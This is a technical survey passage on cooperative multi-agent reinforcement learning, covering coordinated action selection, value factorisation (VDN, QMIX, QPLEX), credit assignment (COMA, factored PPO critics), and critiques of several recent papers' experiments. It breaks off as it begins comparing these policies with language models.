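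In the four-agent permutation game, missing arrows limit how many solutions the team can use reliably. In a line, each agent sees only its predecessor's number. The team can still use several solutions if it pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The first agent picks any number, the second takes that number's partner, the third picks either number from the other pair, and the fourth takes the remaining number. This covers 8 of the 24 solutions, the most a line can cover without ever failing.

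Fewer arrows can also reduce the delay, because agents with no path of arrows between them can choose at the same time. One leader with four followers needs two rounds of choosing, while five agents in a line need five rounds.

In the practical version, a network takes all the agents' observations and outputs the agents' order and which arrows to keep, so an agent's parents can change at each timestep. As long as any arrows remain, the team has to communicate twice, first to send the agents' observations to this network and then to send the parents' actions to their children.

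Chen and Zhang first tested fixed graphs in a small game where they could calculate the gradients exactly. The full graph gave the best results but still missed the optimum, because some combinations of state and parent actions became too rare for the convergence proof to apply. With five agents, a line graph did about as well as the full graph, but with three it did poorly.

The network then learned the graph itself in Aloha, a game in which ten islands on a 2×5 grid each decide whether to send a message. The team earns 0.1 for each message that gets through and loses 10 for a collision between neighbours. The learned graph did about as well as the full graph, and both beat independent policies. But in this game the agents sent both their actions and their observations along the graph's arrows, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

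The StarCraft tests are cleaner because agents passed only actions along the arrows. Without an incentive to remove arrows, the network kept almost all of them on the map with six hydralisks against eight zealots, and about 70% with the mixed army. Chen and Zhang therefore added a penalty $\alpha\,|\rho - \eta|$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of possible arrows in use. During training, they lowered the target $\eta$ from 1 to 0 and then raised the weight $\alpha$. On the hydralisk map, performance fell almost to the level of independent policies when $\alpha$ rose, but soon recovered.

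At the end of training, no arrows remained on either map, so the agents were sampling their actions independently. They still did better than agents that had trained independently from the start. This suggests that the arrows helped the agents learn and that the agents could then play without them, though five runs per map is modest evidence.

### Dependence during training only

Wang, Ye and Lu (2022), in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, make this the basis of their design. Each agent has a set of independent logits, computed from its own history, and a correction that depends on the actions of earlier agents. The program adds the two before the softmax:

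$$z_i^{\text{dep}}(a_i) = z_i^{\text{ind}}(a_i) + b_i(a_i, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Suppose the first unit at the fork has independent logits of 2 for left and 0 for right, and the second has 0 for left and 2 for right. If the first unit goes left, the second gets no correction and goes right with probability 0.88. If the first goes right, a correction of +4 to the second unit's left logit changes its logits to 4 for left and 2 for right, so it goes left with probability 0.88. The pair succeeds 88% of the time with the correction and 79% without it. If each unit takes its most probable option, the pair always succeeds, even without the correction.

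During training, the dependent policy plays the games, and the independent policy learns from recordings of them. After training, the program discards the corrections, and each agent acts on its own history.

Wang and colleagues prove that every dependent policy has an independent counterpart with the same expected return. In their example, the dependent policy plays (A, A) and (B, B) half the time each, and the independent policy always plays (A, A). The proof assumes full observability, where a deterministic product policy can already achieve the best return. With hidden information, the result can fail, and then no training method can make an independent policy match the dependent policy's return. This happens at the fork when only the first unit can see which corridor is passable.

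The theorem also does not guarantee that the agents will find the independent policy. Wang and colleagues tested this in a game with two agents, four actions each and two equally good joint actions. Both the dependent and the independent policy reached an optimum in all five runs. MAPPO never did, and the most successful of the other methods did in three.

In StarCraft, the method matched or beat the best of four competitors on 16 of 18 maps. Its lead was larger on two modified maps where the soldiers had a shorter sight range and no information about their allies. On the four maps where Wang and colleagues tracked both policies, the independent one performed about as well as the dependent one throughout training. The soldiers see only part of the map, so the earlier actions could have given them useful information, but they evidently didn't need it there. A control version that never learned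 a dependent policy did worse on all four maps in that comparison, the most direct evidence that dependence during training helps.

### Exchanging information before anyone acts

Conditional policy factorisation cannot help agents that lack the information they need at the moment of acting. Gupta and colleagues' Action-Graph Policies address this by combining the agents' observations at every timestep:

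1. The program creates a node for each option of each agent. Six agents with two options each have 12 nodes. A small network computes each node's vector from the agent's observation and the option.
2. Two attention layers update every node with a weighted mixture of all the nodes, including those of other agents.
3. The program averages the nodes of each agent's legal options into a vector $\kappa_i$, the agent's *coordination context*.
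4. Each agent scores its options using its own observation and its context, and takes the one with the highest score. During training it sometimes takes a random option instead.

No agent receives another agent's chosen action at any step. Gupta and colleagues write the resulting joint policy as

$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid \mathbf{o}) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1, \kappa_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_n(a_n \mid o_n, \kappa_n)$$

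and describe the agents' actions as dependent through the shared graph. But the program calculates $\kappa_i$ from the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ without any random step. Once $\mathbf{o}$ is fixed, every context is fixed too, and the formula is an ordinary product of separate distributions. In evaluation, the agents always take their highest-scoring option, so there is no randomness left to correlate. Any correlation in a record of the actions alone comes from shared information, as with the lamp at the fork.

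Action-Graph Policies therefore belong with the encoder-only version of the Multi-Agent Transformer, whose agents also share their observations and then choose independently.

One of Gupta and colleagues' proofs requires more than this. They claim that in a game without observations, where exactly one agent must act, an Action-Graph Policy can pick each agent equally often and never fail. They assume that the attention layers can produce a random draw that all the agents share. The published algorithm contains no such draw, and without observations its contexts never change. Feeding the same random number to every agent would repair the proof, but this method would work just as well for agents without an action graph.

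### The Top-K experiment

The main test of Action-Graph Policies is the game described earlier, in which six agents each have a private number and the two with the highest numbers must act. The team earns 1 if exactly those two act and −1 otherwise. After three million one-step games, Action-Graph Policies succeeded 95.7% of the time. The seven other methods ranged from 23.2% for QMIX, which splits the value function, to 45.0% for deep coordination graphs (DCG).

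Gupta and colleagues' limit of 0.329 for independent policies applies only when each agent sees just its own number. Each agent's coordination context can contain all six numbers, so the gain comes from shared information.

The limit does not apply to DCG either. Wang and colleagues explain that coordination-graph methods need communication during execution to find the best joint action. These methods score single actions and pairs of actions, and the agents exchange messages to search for the joint action with the highest total. Such scores can represent the Top-K game exactly. For example, suppose each agent $i$ that acts adds $3 + 0.1u_i$ points, where $u_i$ is its private number, and every pair that acts together loses 2 points. The total is then highest when only the two agents with the highest numbers act. DCG's result of 45.0% is therefore better explained by how well it learned or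 searched than by any limit on independent agents.

Gupta and colleagues tested three changes to their design:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No links between different agents' nodes | Fell to about the level of the other methods |
| No action graph at all | Same failure |
| Policy-gradient learning instead of Q-learning | High success, similar to the original |

The paper concludes that modelling relations between actions is essential. But both failed versions also kept the agents from receiving one another's numbers, so the missing information alone could explain the failures. A better control would give every agent all six numbers through an ordinary network without action nodes.

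In a second version of the game, the team loses 0.5 if two agents whose numbers differ by less than 0.1 both act. Action-Graph Policies succeeded about 96% of the time, while the other methods did worse than in the first version. Choosing the top two agents is still always right, since a reward of 0.5 is better than −1, so the agents need the same information as before.

Unequal information also affects the comparison in more complex games. Gupta and colleagues report the highest final return on six tasks in which simple particles move on a plane. In one, a speaker sees the target but cannot move, and a listener must reach it using only the speaker's messages. The action graph includes the speaker's observation, so the listener's context can contain the target before the speaker sends a message. An independent learner first has to develop a code for the messages.

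All the agents can choose at the same time, so the delay does not grow with each additional agent as it does in a chain. However, the attention layers compare each agent's options with all the options of all the agents. Five units with 10 options each have 50 nodes and need 2,500 comparisons per attention head and layer, while attention between whole agents needs 25. With 100 units, the two methods need 1,000,000 and 10,000 comparisons.

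### Filling in a joint action over several rounds

Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, use a method from text and image generation. Diffusion models learn to restore damaged data, and a program can then generate new data by starting from pure damage. Here the damage consists of blanks in the joint action. (The technical name for a blank is "mask", but it has nothing to do with an action mask.) One timestep works as follows:

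1. Every agent's place in the joint action starts blank.
2. A transformer reads the state and the partly completed joint action, and outputs a distribution for each blank.
3. The program fills some of the blanks at random, sampling each from its own distribution.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until no blanks remain, and sends the joint action to the environment.

When the program chooses several agents' actions in the same round, those actions cannot depend on each other, but they can depend on all the actions chosen in earlier rounds. A single round therefore gives a product policy. With more rounds, the actions can be correlated even when every observation is fixed, and the agents have no fixed order.

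Suppose the network has learned to use both solutions at the fork equally often, and each unit is equally likely to get its action in any of $N$ rounds. The units get their actions in the same round with probability $1/N$, in which case they collide half the time. The collision rate is therefore $1/(2N)$, or 50% with one round, 25% with two and 5% with ten.

#### Training towards a target distribution

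The training method first defines an improved version of the current policy and then fits the network to it. With $A(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the advantage of a joint action, the target is

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(\mathbf{a} \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{A(s, \mathbf{a})/\lambda}$$

where a smaller temperature $\lambda$ allows bigger changes. If both units at the fork currently toss fair coins, the good joint actions have an advantage of +0.5 and the collisions −0.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target gives each good joint action a probability of 0.44 and each collision 0.06. No pair of independent heads can match this target, because 0.44 × 0.44 is not equal to 0.06 × 0.06.

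Ma and colleagues compare two ways of fitting the network. The *forward* version minimises the divergence from the target to the policy, which favours covering every good joint action. It samples joint actions from the old policy, gives more weight to those with a high advantage, blanks out parts of them, and trains the network to restore them.

The *reverse* version minimises the opposite divergence, which favours concentrating on the best joint actions. This would normally require the probability of the complete joint action, which is impractical to compute because it means adding up all the orders in which the program could fill the blanks to reach that action. The reverse version therefore treats each round as a separate decision, assigns each one the advantage of the finished joint action, and limits the size of the updates as PPO does.

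#### Football results and cost

Ma and colleagues compared both versions with a plain autoregressive transformer, MAT and MAPPO in simulated football. These are mean win rates over 20 runs:

| Scenario | Diffusion, reverse | Diffusion, forward | Autoregressive | MAT | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 99.2% | 96.8% | 74.1% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Hard counterattack | 98.2% | 96.5% | 35.2% | 87.1% | 64.2% |
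| Corner | 97.1% | 94.1% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| Five against five | 99.1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| Eleven against eleven | 99.4% | 98.1% | 33.1% | 91.3% | 53.9% |
| Eleven against eleven, a tenth of the training | 0.0% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 4.8% |

The plain autoregressive policy did much worse than diffusion, and its results were unreliable. In the hard counterattack, the confidence interval for its mean win rate ran from 0.5% to 66.5%. MAT also chooses actions one agent at a time, yet it won 91.3% of the full games, so choosing in sequence cannot explain most of the difference between the autoregressive policy's 33.1% and diffusion's 99.4%.

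Ma and colleagues suspect that the fixed order of agents hurt the plain version's performance, since MAT trains with random orders. MAT also has a different architecture, so testing this explanation would require shuffling the agents in the plain version. Diffusion is more fairly compared with MAT, which it beats by about 8 points in the full game and about 11 in the hard counterattack.

In the last row, the forward version of diffusion learned far more than the reverse version from 100 million steps, but the reverse version did slightly better after a billion. The forward version can also collapse if the limit on each policy change is too loose, probably because the policy becomes nearly deterministic and its training data lose variety.

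Ma and colleagues criticise autoregressive policies for their slow, sequential generation, but in football they set the number of rounds equal to the number of players, so with eleven players their network also runs eleven times in sequence. Their method can require more total computation, because each round processes all eleven players, while an efficient autoregressive decoder stores its earlier results and processes only the next agent.

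Their other experiments did use fewer rounds. In one, the policy wrote DNA sequences of 200 letters and scored well with far fewer than 200 rounds. In another, it planned 32 moves at a time for a single player in Atari video games, and 4 or 8 rounds were enough when the program excluded the least probable options. Letters in a sequence and successive moves by one player may depend on one another less than the simultaneous actions of a football team do, so a team might need more rounds.

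## How value functions are factorised and credit reaches each head

Every design described so far sends one joint action to the environment and, in the usual team setting, receives one reward. The training program has to use this single number to compute how to change the logits of every head.

Suppose 20 units each choose a good or a bad option by tossing a coin, and each choice adds +1 or −1 to the team's reward. A unit that picks the good option instead of the bad one raises the average reward by 2, but the other 19 units' choices add noise with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Even when a unit picks its good option, the total is negative 32% of the time, and a plain policy-gradient update then makes the good option less probable. These errors average out over many samples, but the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team.

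Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. Value-based methods address it by building the team's value from separate terms. Policy-gradient methods can give each agent its own baseline, or split the critic the same way value-based methods split the team's value.

### The Individual-Global-Max condition

Letting each unit maximise its own term $Q_i$ works only if the separate choices together form the joint action with the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$:

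$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\Big)$$

This is the *Individual-Global-Max* (IGM) condition, which *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits to Son and colleagues (2019).

A factorisation can fit the payoffs perfectly and still violate IGM. At the fork, let each unit score left as 1 and right as 0, and combine the scores as $|Q_1 - Q_2|$. The result is 1 when the units take different corridors and 0 when they collide, which matches the payoffs. But left has the higher score for both units, so both choose it and collide.

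Gupta and colleagues use a similar example to argue that value decomposition cannot overcome the limits of independent action. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each agent's own term favours 1. A third term, which depends on both actions, makes (0, 0) worth 3 and (1, 1) worth only 2. If each agent maximises only its own term, they choose (1, 1). This example violates IGM, so it does not apply to the three methods described next, which satisfy IGM by construction and have no such pairwise term.

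In $Q_i$, only the differences between agent $i$'s options are meaningful. If the total is a sum, for example, adding 10 to every score of one agent and subtracting 10 from every score of another changes neither the total nor any agent's choice. $Q_i$ is also not the return that agent $i$ can expect, because there is no individual reward.

### VDN, QMIX and QPLEX

*Value-Decomposition Networks* (VDN) add the terms up:

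$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

IGM holds because raising any term raises the sum. But when one unit switches actions, the total changes by the same amount whatever the other units do. Suppose two units earn 1 if both attack and 0 otherwise. In any sum of per-unit values, the values of (attack, attack) and (hold, hold) must add up to the same number as those of (attack, hold) and (hold, attack). Here the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to 0, so VDN cannot represent this game.

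*QMIX* replaces the sum with a small mixing network that also receives the state:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = g_{\text{mix}}\big(Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, Q_n(h_n, a_n);\, s\big), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The mixing network's weights cannot be negative, so a higher individual score never lowers the total. This preserves IGM and allows combinations such as the minimum of the two scores, which is right for the joint attack. However, apart from ties, each unit must rank its options in the same order whatever its partner does. The fork violates this constraint because the second unit's ranking reverses when the first unit changes corridor.

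*QPLEX* mixes advantages instead of values. An agent's advantage here is its score for an option minus its highest score, $A_i = Q_i - \max Q_i$, so it is 0 for the best option and negative for the rest. The joint advantage is

$$A_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = f_{\text{mix}}\big(A_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, A_n(h_n, a_n);\, s, \mathbf{a}\big)$$

The mixing function also takes the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ as input, so it can weight the same individual advantages differently for different joint actions. According to Fu and colleagues, QPLEX can represent every function that satisfies IGM.

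*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces IGM to the condition that the joint advantage is negative exactly when at least one individual advantage is negative. It gives a formula for all functions that satisfy this condition, $Q = w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, f(u_1, \dots, u_n) + b(\mathbf{h})$. The term $b$ is the value of the best joint action, $f$ combines the individual advantages $u_i$, and $w$ rescales the result separately for each joint action.

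### The best fit at the fork

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the scores that VDN learns when the agents choose independently while collecting data. With $y$ for the learning target, which at the fork is just the reward, agent $i$'s score is

$$Q_i(a_i) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid a_i] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[y] + c_i$$

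where the constants $c_i$ are arbitrary but add up to zero. The first term is the average result when agent $i$ takes the action, with the other agents behaving as they do in the data.

If both units at the fork choose by tossing fair coins, the average result is 0.5 for every option and for the whole game. Apart from the constants, each score is then 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The scores sum to 0.5 for all four joint actions, so the estimate contains no information about which corridor to take.

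The other methods can do better, and so can VDN with different data. These are the best possible fits, with the mean squared error over the data used:

| Method and data | (left, right) | (right, left) | (left, left) | (right, right) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| VDN, fair coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| QMIX, fair coins, favouring a solution | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
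| QMIX, fair coins, favouring a collision | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 |
| QPLEX, fair coins | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| VDN, mostly (left, right) | 0.995 | −0.805 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.009 |

When two units must take different corridors to avoid colliding, QMIX has two kinds of best fit to the payoffs, both with the same error. One sends the units into different corridors, while the other gives left the higher score for both units, so they collide. QPLEX can get arbitrarily close to the true payoffs by valuing one solution very slightly below the other.

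In the last row, each unit takes its usual corridor 95% of the time and the other one 5%. VDN then estimates the value of the units' usual joint action almost exactly, but its estimate for the other solution, which rarely appears in the data, is far off. The units still earn 1 when they follow their scores.

Fu and colleagues prove that no method satisfying IGM can represent the payoffs of this game exactly. If the first unit's scores favour left, the estimate for (right, left) must be lower than the estimate for the best joint action, although both are worth 1. If neither unit's scores favour a corridor, all four joint actions tie. Fu and colleagues conclude that value decomposition fails to converge in this game and may not find the optimal policy.

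The theorem limits the accuracy of the estimates, but the team only needs the highest estimate to belong to an optimal joint action. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX with *ε-greedy* exploration, in which each agent usually takes its highest-scoring action and occasionally a random one. All three methods learned a value of about 1 for one of the two solutions. The errors of VDN and QMIX over the full table grew during training, because the other entries could take almost any value. QPLEX's error kept falling but never reached zero.

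Value decomposition failed in Bridge, the grid game in which one of two agents has to wait. Over three runs, QMIX scored −1.18 on average and QPLEX −1.48, while the best possible score is −0.48. Fu and colleagues attribute this to limits on what value decomposition can represent. Another possible cause is that the QMIX and QPLEX agents may have lacked a way to break symmetry, since the observations in Bridge are symmetric and Fu and colleagues describe adding an agent ID only for their policy-gradient agents.

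In larger games, the paper's policy-gradient agents with IDs matched or beat RODE, a value-decomposition method, on nine of ten StarCraft maps. Separate policy networks also beat CDS, which adds exploration rewards to value decomposition, in five of six football scenarios. In the sixth, CDS won 87% of games and the separate networks won 53%. The methods differ in much more than how they represent values, so these results provide little evidence for or against the theorem.

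### Does the constraint have to be built in?

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, removed the restriction on QMIX's weights. In earlier tests on difficult matrix games, neither the restricted nor the unrestricted version learned the best joint action from uniformly random data. Hu and colleagues report that, with ε-greedy data, the unrestricted version reliably found that action and also beat monotonic methods on larger benchmarks.

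They also try to prove that a perfect fit is unstable if its greedy joint action is not the best one, so that learning moves away from it until IGM holds. They look for a direction in which the loss curves downwards from such a fit. But the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, which is never negative, so a perfect fit, where it equals zero, is already a global minimum and the loss cannot fall in any direction. The experimental results may well be right, but this argument does not explain them. The analysis also assumes a single best joint action, which excludes the fork.

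Wang and colleagues give a different reason to prefer data from the current policy. In games with several steps, VDN computes new learning targets from its own estimates, so errors can feed back into later updates. They show that these estimates can grow without limit. If the agents collect data with their current policies, a stable solution exists, and learning that starts close enough to the optimum converges. They also prove that methods that can represent every function satisfying IGM converge to the optimum from any starting point. Both results assume that each agent's observation reveals the full state.

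### Relative overgeneralisation

The *climbing game* is a standard test with two agents and three options each. In a common version, the payoffs are:

| | Second: A | Second: B | Second: C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| First: B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| First: C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best joint action is (A, A), worth 11. But while the partner still chooses at random, A has a one-in-three chance of a payoff of −30, so it looks bad to both agents. C never brings a large penalty and has the highest average payoff, so both agents learn to choose it and receive 5. This is *relative overgeneralisation*, in which an agent judges an action by its average payoff over the partner's actions, including those the partner would stop choosing after learning.

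VDN's formula contains this average. With uniform data, its best fit estimates (C, C) at 8.8 and (A, A) at −9.2. The estimates are wrong, as they were at the fork, but here the highest estimate is also for the wrong joint action.

Data from the current policy help only partly. When the second agent nearly always chooses C, the first does better with B, which earns 6 points. The second agent then switches to B as well, which raises the reward to 7. The agents stop improving there, because moving to A alone would lower the reward by 37 points. If the partner chooses only between A and B, A is better only when the partner picks A more than 47% of the time.

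QPLEX can represent the whole table, for example by giving both agents an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for each other option. The joint action (B, B) is worth 4 less than the best one and its individual advantages add up to −2, so its weight is 2. The joint action (A, B) is worth 41 less and its advantages add up to −1, so its weight is 41. Because the weights depend on the joint action, the penalty for a mismatch does not lower the score of A.

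As in the game with a safe and a risky branch, choosing in sequence solves the problem if the second agent has learned to respond well. The first agent then compares payoffs of 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the other methods' poor results in their penalised Top-K game to relative overgeneralisation, but the results could also be due to information the agents lack.

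### COMA's counterfactual baseline

If a policy-gradient method uses a single baseline $V(s)$, every agent gets the same advantage. COMA, a method from 2018 whose name stands for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, computes a separate one for each agent:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The sum is the average value of the joint action if agent $i$ chose again while the other agents' actions stayed the same.

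With just two of the coin-tossing units from the start of this section, the reward is 0 when the first picks its good option and the second picks its bad one. The average reward is also 0, so the shared advantage is 0 and neither unit learns anything. For the first unit, COMA keeps the partner's −1 fixed and averages over the unit's own options, which gives a baseline of −1 and an advantage of +1. For the second unit, the baseline is +1 and the advantage is −1. With 20 units, each advantage would still be +1 or −1, without any noise from the other 19.

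This precision depends on an accurate critic for joint actions, which is hard to learn for the reasons above. For five units with 10 actions each, COMA also needs 50 critic values per timestep, while a shared baseline needs one.

VDN's formula has a similar structure, and Wang and colleagues describe it as implicit counterfactual credit assignment. But VDN averages over the other agents' actions, while COMA holds them fixed at the actions taken. COMA's advantages also need not add up to the joint advantage, unlike those in the Multi-Agent Transformer's theorem. At the fork, if both units toss fair coins and take different corridors, COMA gives each an advantage of +0.5, for a total of +1, but the joint advantage is +0.5.

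COMA's baseline removes noise from the update but leaves its average unchanged, because the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action. It therefore doesn't prevent relative overgeneralisation. In the climbing game with a random partner, the average update still favours action C.

### One probability ratio or one per head

With several heads, the designer can apply PPO's limit on the ratio of new to old probabilities either to the joint action or to each sub-action. The joint ratio is the product of the separate ones:

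$$r(\mathbf{a}) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} r_h(a_h)$$

Suppose 20 heads each raise the probability of their sampled option by 2%. The joint ratio is then $1.02^{20} \approx 1.49$. With a common clipping limit of 20%, an action with a positive advantage gives no further learning signal to any head. Ten heads are enough to pass the limit, since $1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$.

If the program clips each head separately, each of the 20 heads can keep changing until its own probability ratio reaches 1.2. The joint action could then become $1.2^{20} \approx 38$ times as probable, a much larger change than PPO's limit is meant to allow. The Multi-Agent Transformer also clips each agent separately. Even with a limit of 5%, 27 marines could raise the probability of a joint action by a factor of 3.7. Keeping the joint change across 20 heads within 20% would limit each head to a change of about 0.9%.

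Large changes in individual heads can also cancel out in the joint ratio. If ten heads have a ratio of 1.25 and ten have a ratio of 0.8, the product is 1 and clipping has no effect.

The choice matters more when updates are noisy, because under a joint limit, random updates to a head whose action didn't matter can use up part of the permitted change. Flavin and Sen, who constrain the change in the joint policy, suspect this is one reason their method of weighting heads works well for discrete actions.

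### Flavin and Sen's factored critic

Flavin and Sen's method, VDN-PPO, keeps PPO's independent action heads but splits the critic:

$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) = V(s) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h(s, a_h)$$

Each head's advantages must average zero under the current policy, so that $V$ remains the policy's expected return. They define a head's *importance* in a state as the range of its advantages, and turn this into a weight:

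$$I_h(s) = \max_a A_h(s, a) - \min_a A_h(s, a), \qquad w_h(s) = \frac{I_h(s)^\alpha}{\sum_k I_k(s)^\alpha}$$

If one head's advantages span 3 points and the other's span 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 when $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0$ every head has the same weight. The program raises $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 during training, so the weights take full effect only after the critic has had time to learn.

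PPO normally estimates the advantage from *temporal-difference errors*. The error $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ shows how much better or worse a step turned out than $V$ predicted. VDN-PPO multiplies each error by the head's weight in that state before adding the errors up, with smaller factors for later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(h)} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, w_h(s_{t+l})\, \delta_{t+l}$$

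The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the later errors fade. If the critic is accurate, the weights rescale a head's average update in each state but do not reverse it.

A second version, PPO-MIX, replaces the sum in the critic with a monotonic mixing network. The network depends only on the state and the advantages, while QPLEX's mixing function also receives the joint action. Although Flavin and Sen call the network QPLEX-style, it is closer to QMIX applied to advantages, so it cannot represent every function that satisfies IGM. The network's weights depend on the sampled actions as well as the state, which can bias the updates.

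#### A task with one active head

To test credit assignment, Flavin and Sen built a task with two heads and five options per head. In each state, one head is active. The team gains 1 if that head picks its target option and loses 1 if it picks any other. The inactive head should pick option 0, because any other choice reduces the reward by 0.1. Every new state is random, so actions have no later consequences. An inactive head has to learn from reward differences of 0.1, while the difference between the active head's success and failure is 2.

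They ran each version of PPO 16 times for 100,000 steps:

| Critic | Weights | Final reward | Steps to reach 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | None | 6.7 | Never |
| Additive | Equal | 82.3 | 61,400 |
| Additive | By gradient | 85.3 | 59,900 |
| Additive | By range | 85.9 | 56,900 |
| Monotonic mixing | Equal | 85.3 | 55,800 |
| Monotonic mixing | By gradient | 89.2 | 51,500 |
| Monotonic mixing | By range | 87.4 | 50,200 |

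The weights by gradient are a cheaper approximation that uses the slope of the mixing network at the sampled action.

Splitting the critic raised the reward by more than 75 points. Flavin and Sen attribute this to each head receiving an advantage for its own action. But the versions with equal weights give both heads the same advantage and still get nearly all of the gain, so most of it must come from something else, probably a better estimate of $V$. The separate terms absorb the effects of the actions, which would otherwise add noise when the critic learns a state's value. Giving different heads different credit added only 2 to 4 points and reduced the steps needed to reach 50 by 2% to 10%.

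The weights also reduced noise less than one might expect. The variance of the inactive head's advantage fell only to 83–86% of the active head's. One likely reason is that the estimate includes errors from later timesteps, which are pure noise for both heads in this task.

Flavin and Sen repeated the test with two other families of algorithms. *Deep Q-networks* (DQN) apply Q-learning with a neural network. *Soft actor-critic* (SAC) is an actor-critic method that also rewards the policy for staying random. SAC with a branching critic nearly reached a perfect score within a few thousand steps, while SAC with a single-output critic reached about 50. They say factoring the critic helped every family, but all three DQN versions, including the one without a mixing method, levelled off at about 75. They attribute this ceiling to DQN's random exploratory actions.

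#### Reading a head's importance

Researchers can also use the importance measure to see which head matters in a given state. Weights based on the range correlated at about 0.97 with the head that was actually active. The gradient version trained agents equally well but did not reliably identify the responsible head. Training the critic on older stored data made the importance estimates more accurate but lowered the reward, so Flavin and Sen used only fresh data in their other experiments.

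The measure comes from the critic, so it estimates how much the head's choice affects the return but does not show how the policy network arrived at that choice. An additive critic can also miss importance that comes from a combination of actions. At the fork with fair coins, both options of each unit have the same average result, so both heads have an importance of zero even though their joint choice decides the entire reward. The diagnostic task cannot reveal this weakness because only one head at a time has a large effect.

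### Six factorisations in three families of algorithms

Flavin and Sen's main study compares six ways of handling several sub-actions:

| Factorisation | How it works |
|---|---|
| Independent | A complete network for each sub-action |
| Shared encoder | One trunk with separate heads and no mixing |
| VDN | One trunk, with the heads' advantages added up |
| QPLEX-style | One trunk, with a monotonic mixing network |
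| Autoregressive | A network for each sub-action, which also receives the earlier ones |
| Joint | One output for every complete action |

They combined these with PPO, SAC and DQN, and with discrete, continuous and mixed actions. Some combinations are impossible, such as a joint list of continuous actions. Excluding those left 220 configurations, each run five times, for a total of 1,100 runs.

The study uses four small environments. In Platform, a figure runs, hops or leaps across gaps, and the strength of each movement is adjustable. In Lunar Lander, the program controls a spacecraft's engines. In Hybrid-Shoot, the program selects a target and the coordinates of a shot. In the dependent version, a hit counts only if the shot lands on the selected target. In CoopPush, particles push boulders onto landmarks and can block one another if they push from opposite sides.

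Under PPO with discrete actions, the two factored critics clearly beat the other factorisations, including the autoregressive one. With continuous actions, the choice of factorisation made little difference. Flavin and Sen suggest that policy-gradient methods are especially sensitive to noise, and that passing sampled continuous actions from one network to the next adds more noise than useful information.

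The autoregressive version did best in the *off-policy* families, DQN and SAC, which learn from stored data collected by earlier policies. Flavin and Sen attribute this to its ability to model dependence between sub-actions. But in DQN, fully independent networks, which cannot model such dependence, did about as well. Both versions have a complete network for each sub-action, and Flavin and Sen acknowledge that the extra parameters may have helped. A fairer test would give all the versions the same number of parameters.

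QPLEX-style mixing performed worse in DQN when the number of options per head rose to 11. Joint lists of actions did poorly in all three families, perhaps because networks with layers of 64 to 256 units were too small to score hundreds or thousands of actions. SAC worked best with continuous actions. In Hybrid-Shoot with discrete actions, SAC's reward for randomness was too strong, since the number of useful actions falls with every target hit.

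Flavin and Sen recommend the additive critic as the default because it is simple, needs little computation and is competitive in all three families. They recommend autoregressive actions when the extra computation and delay are acceptable.

These recommendations come from experiments on small problems. The discrete tasks in the main study have at most four heads, and the controller always sees the full state, so the experiments do not test whether the methods help agents that must act on different observations. Flavin and Sen also based the length of training on how long selected standard versions took to converge, which may put slower factorisations at a disadvantage. They rescaled scores to between 0 and 1 before averaging them over environments, so a method's average rank can hide large differences between tasks.

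## How these policies differ from language models

Like the networks described so far, a language model turns its input into logits, applies a softmax and samples. The Multi-Agent Transformer and Sable also take their architectures from language modelling. The differences are mostly outside this computation, and they limit how far methods for studying language models apply to game-playing policies.

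### One timestep and one token

In OpenAI Five, one timestep for the hero Sniper works as follows, according to Berner and colleagues:

1. The game engine supplies 1,200 categorical values and 14,534 other numbers. They include 43 numbers for each of 189 units, and 310 that encode Sniper's own previous command.
2. Small networks turn each unit into an embedding and combine everything into one vector. The program adds Sniper's own embedding to mark which hero this copy of the network controls.
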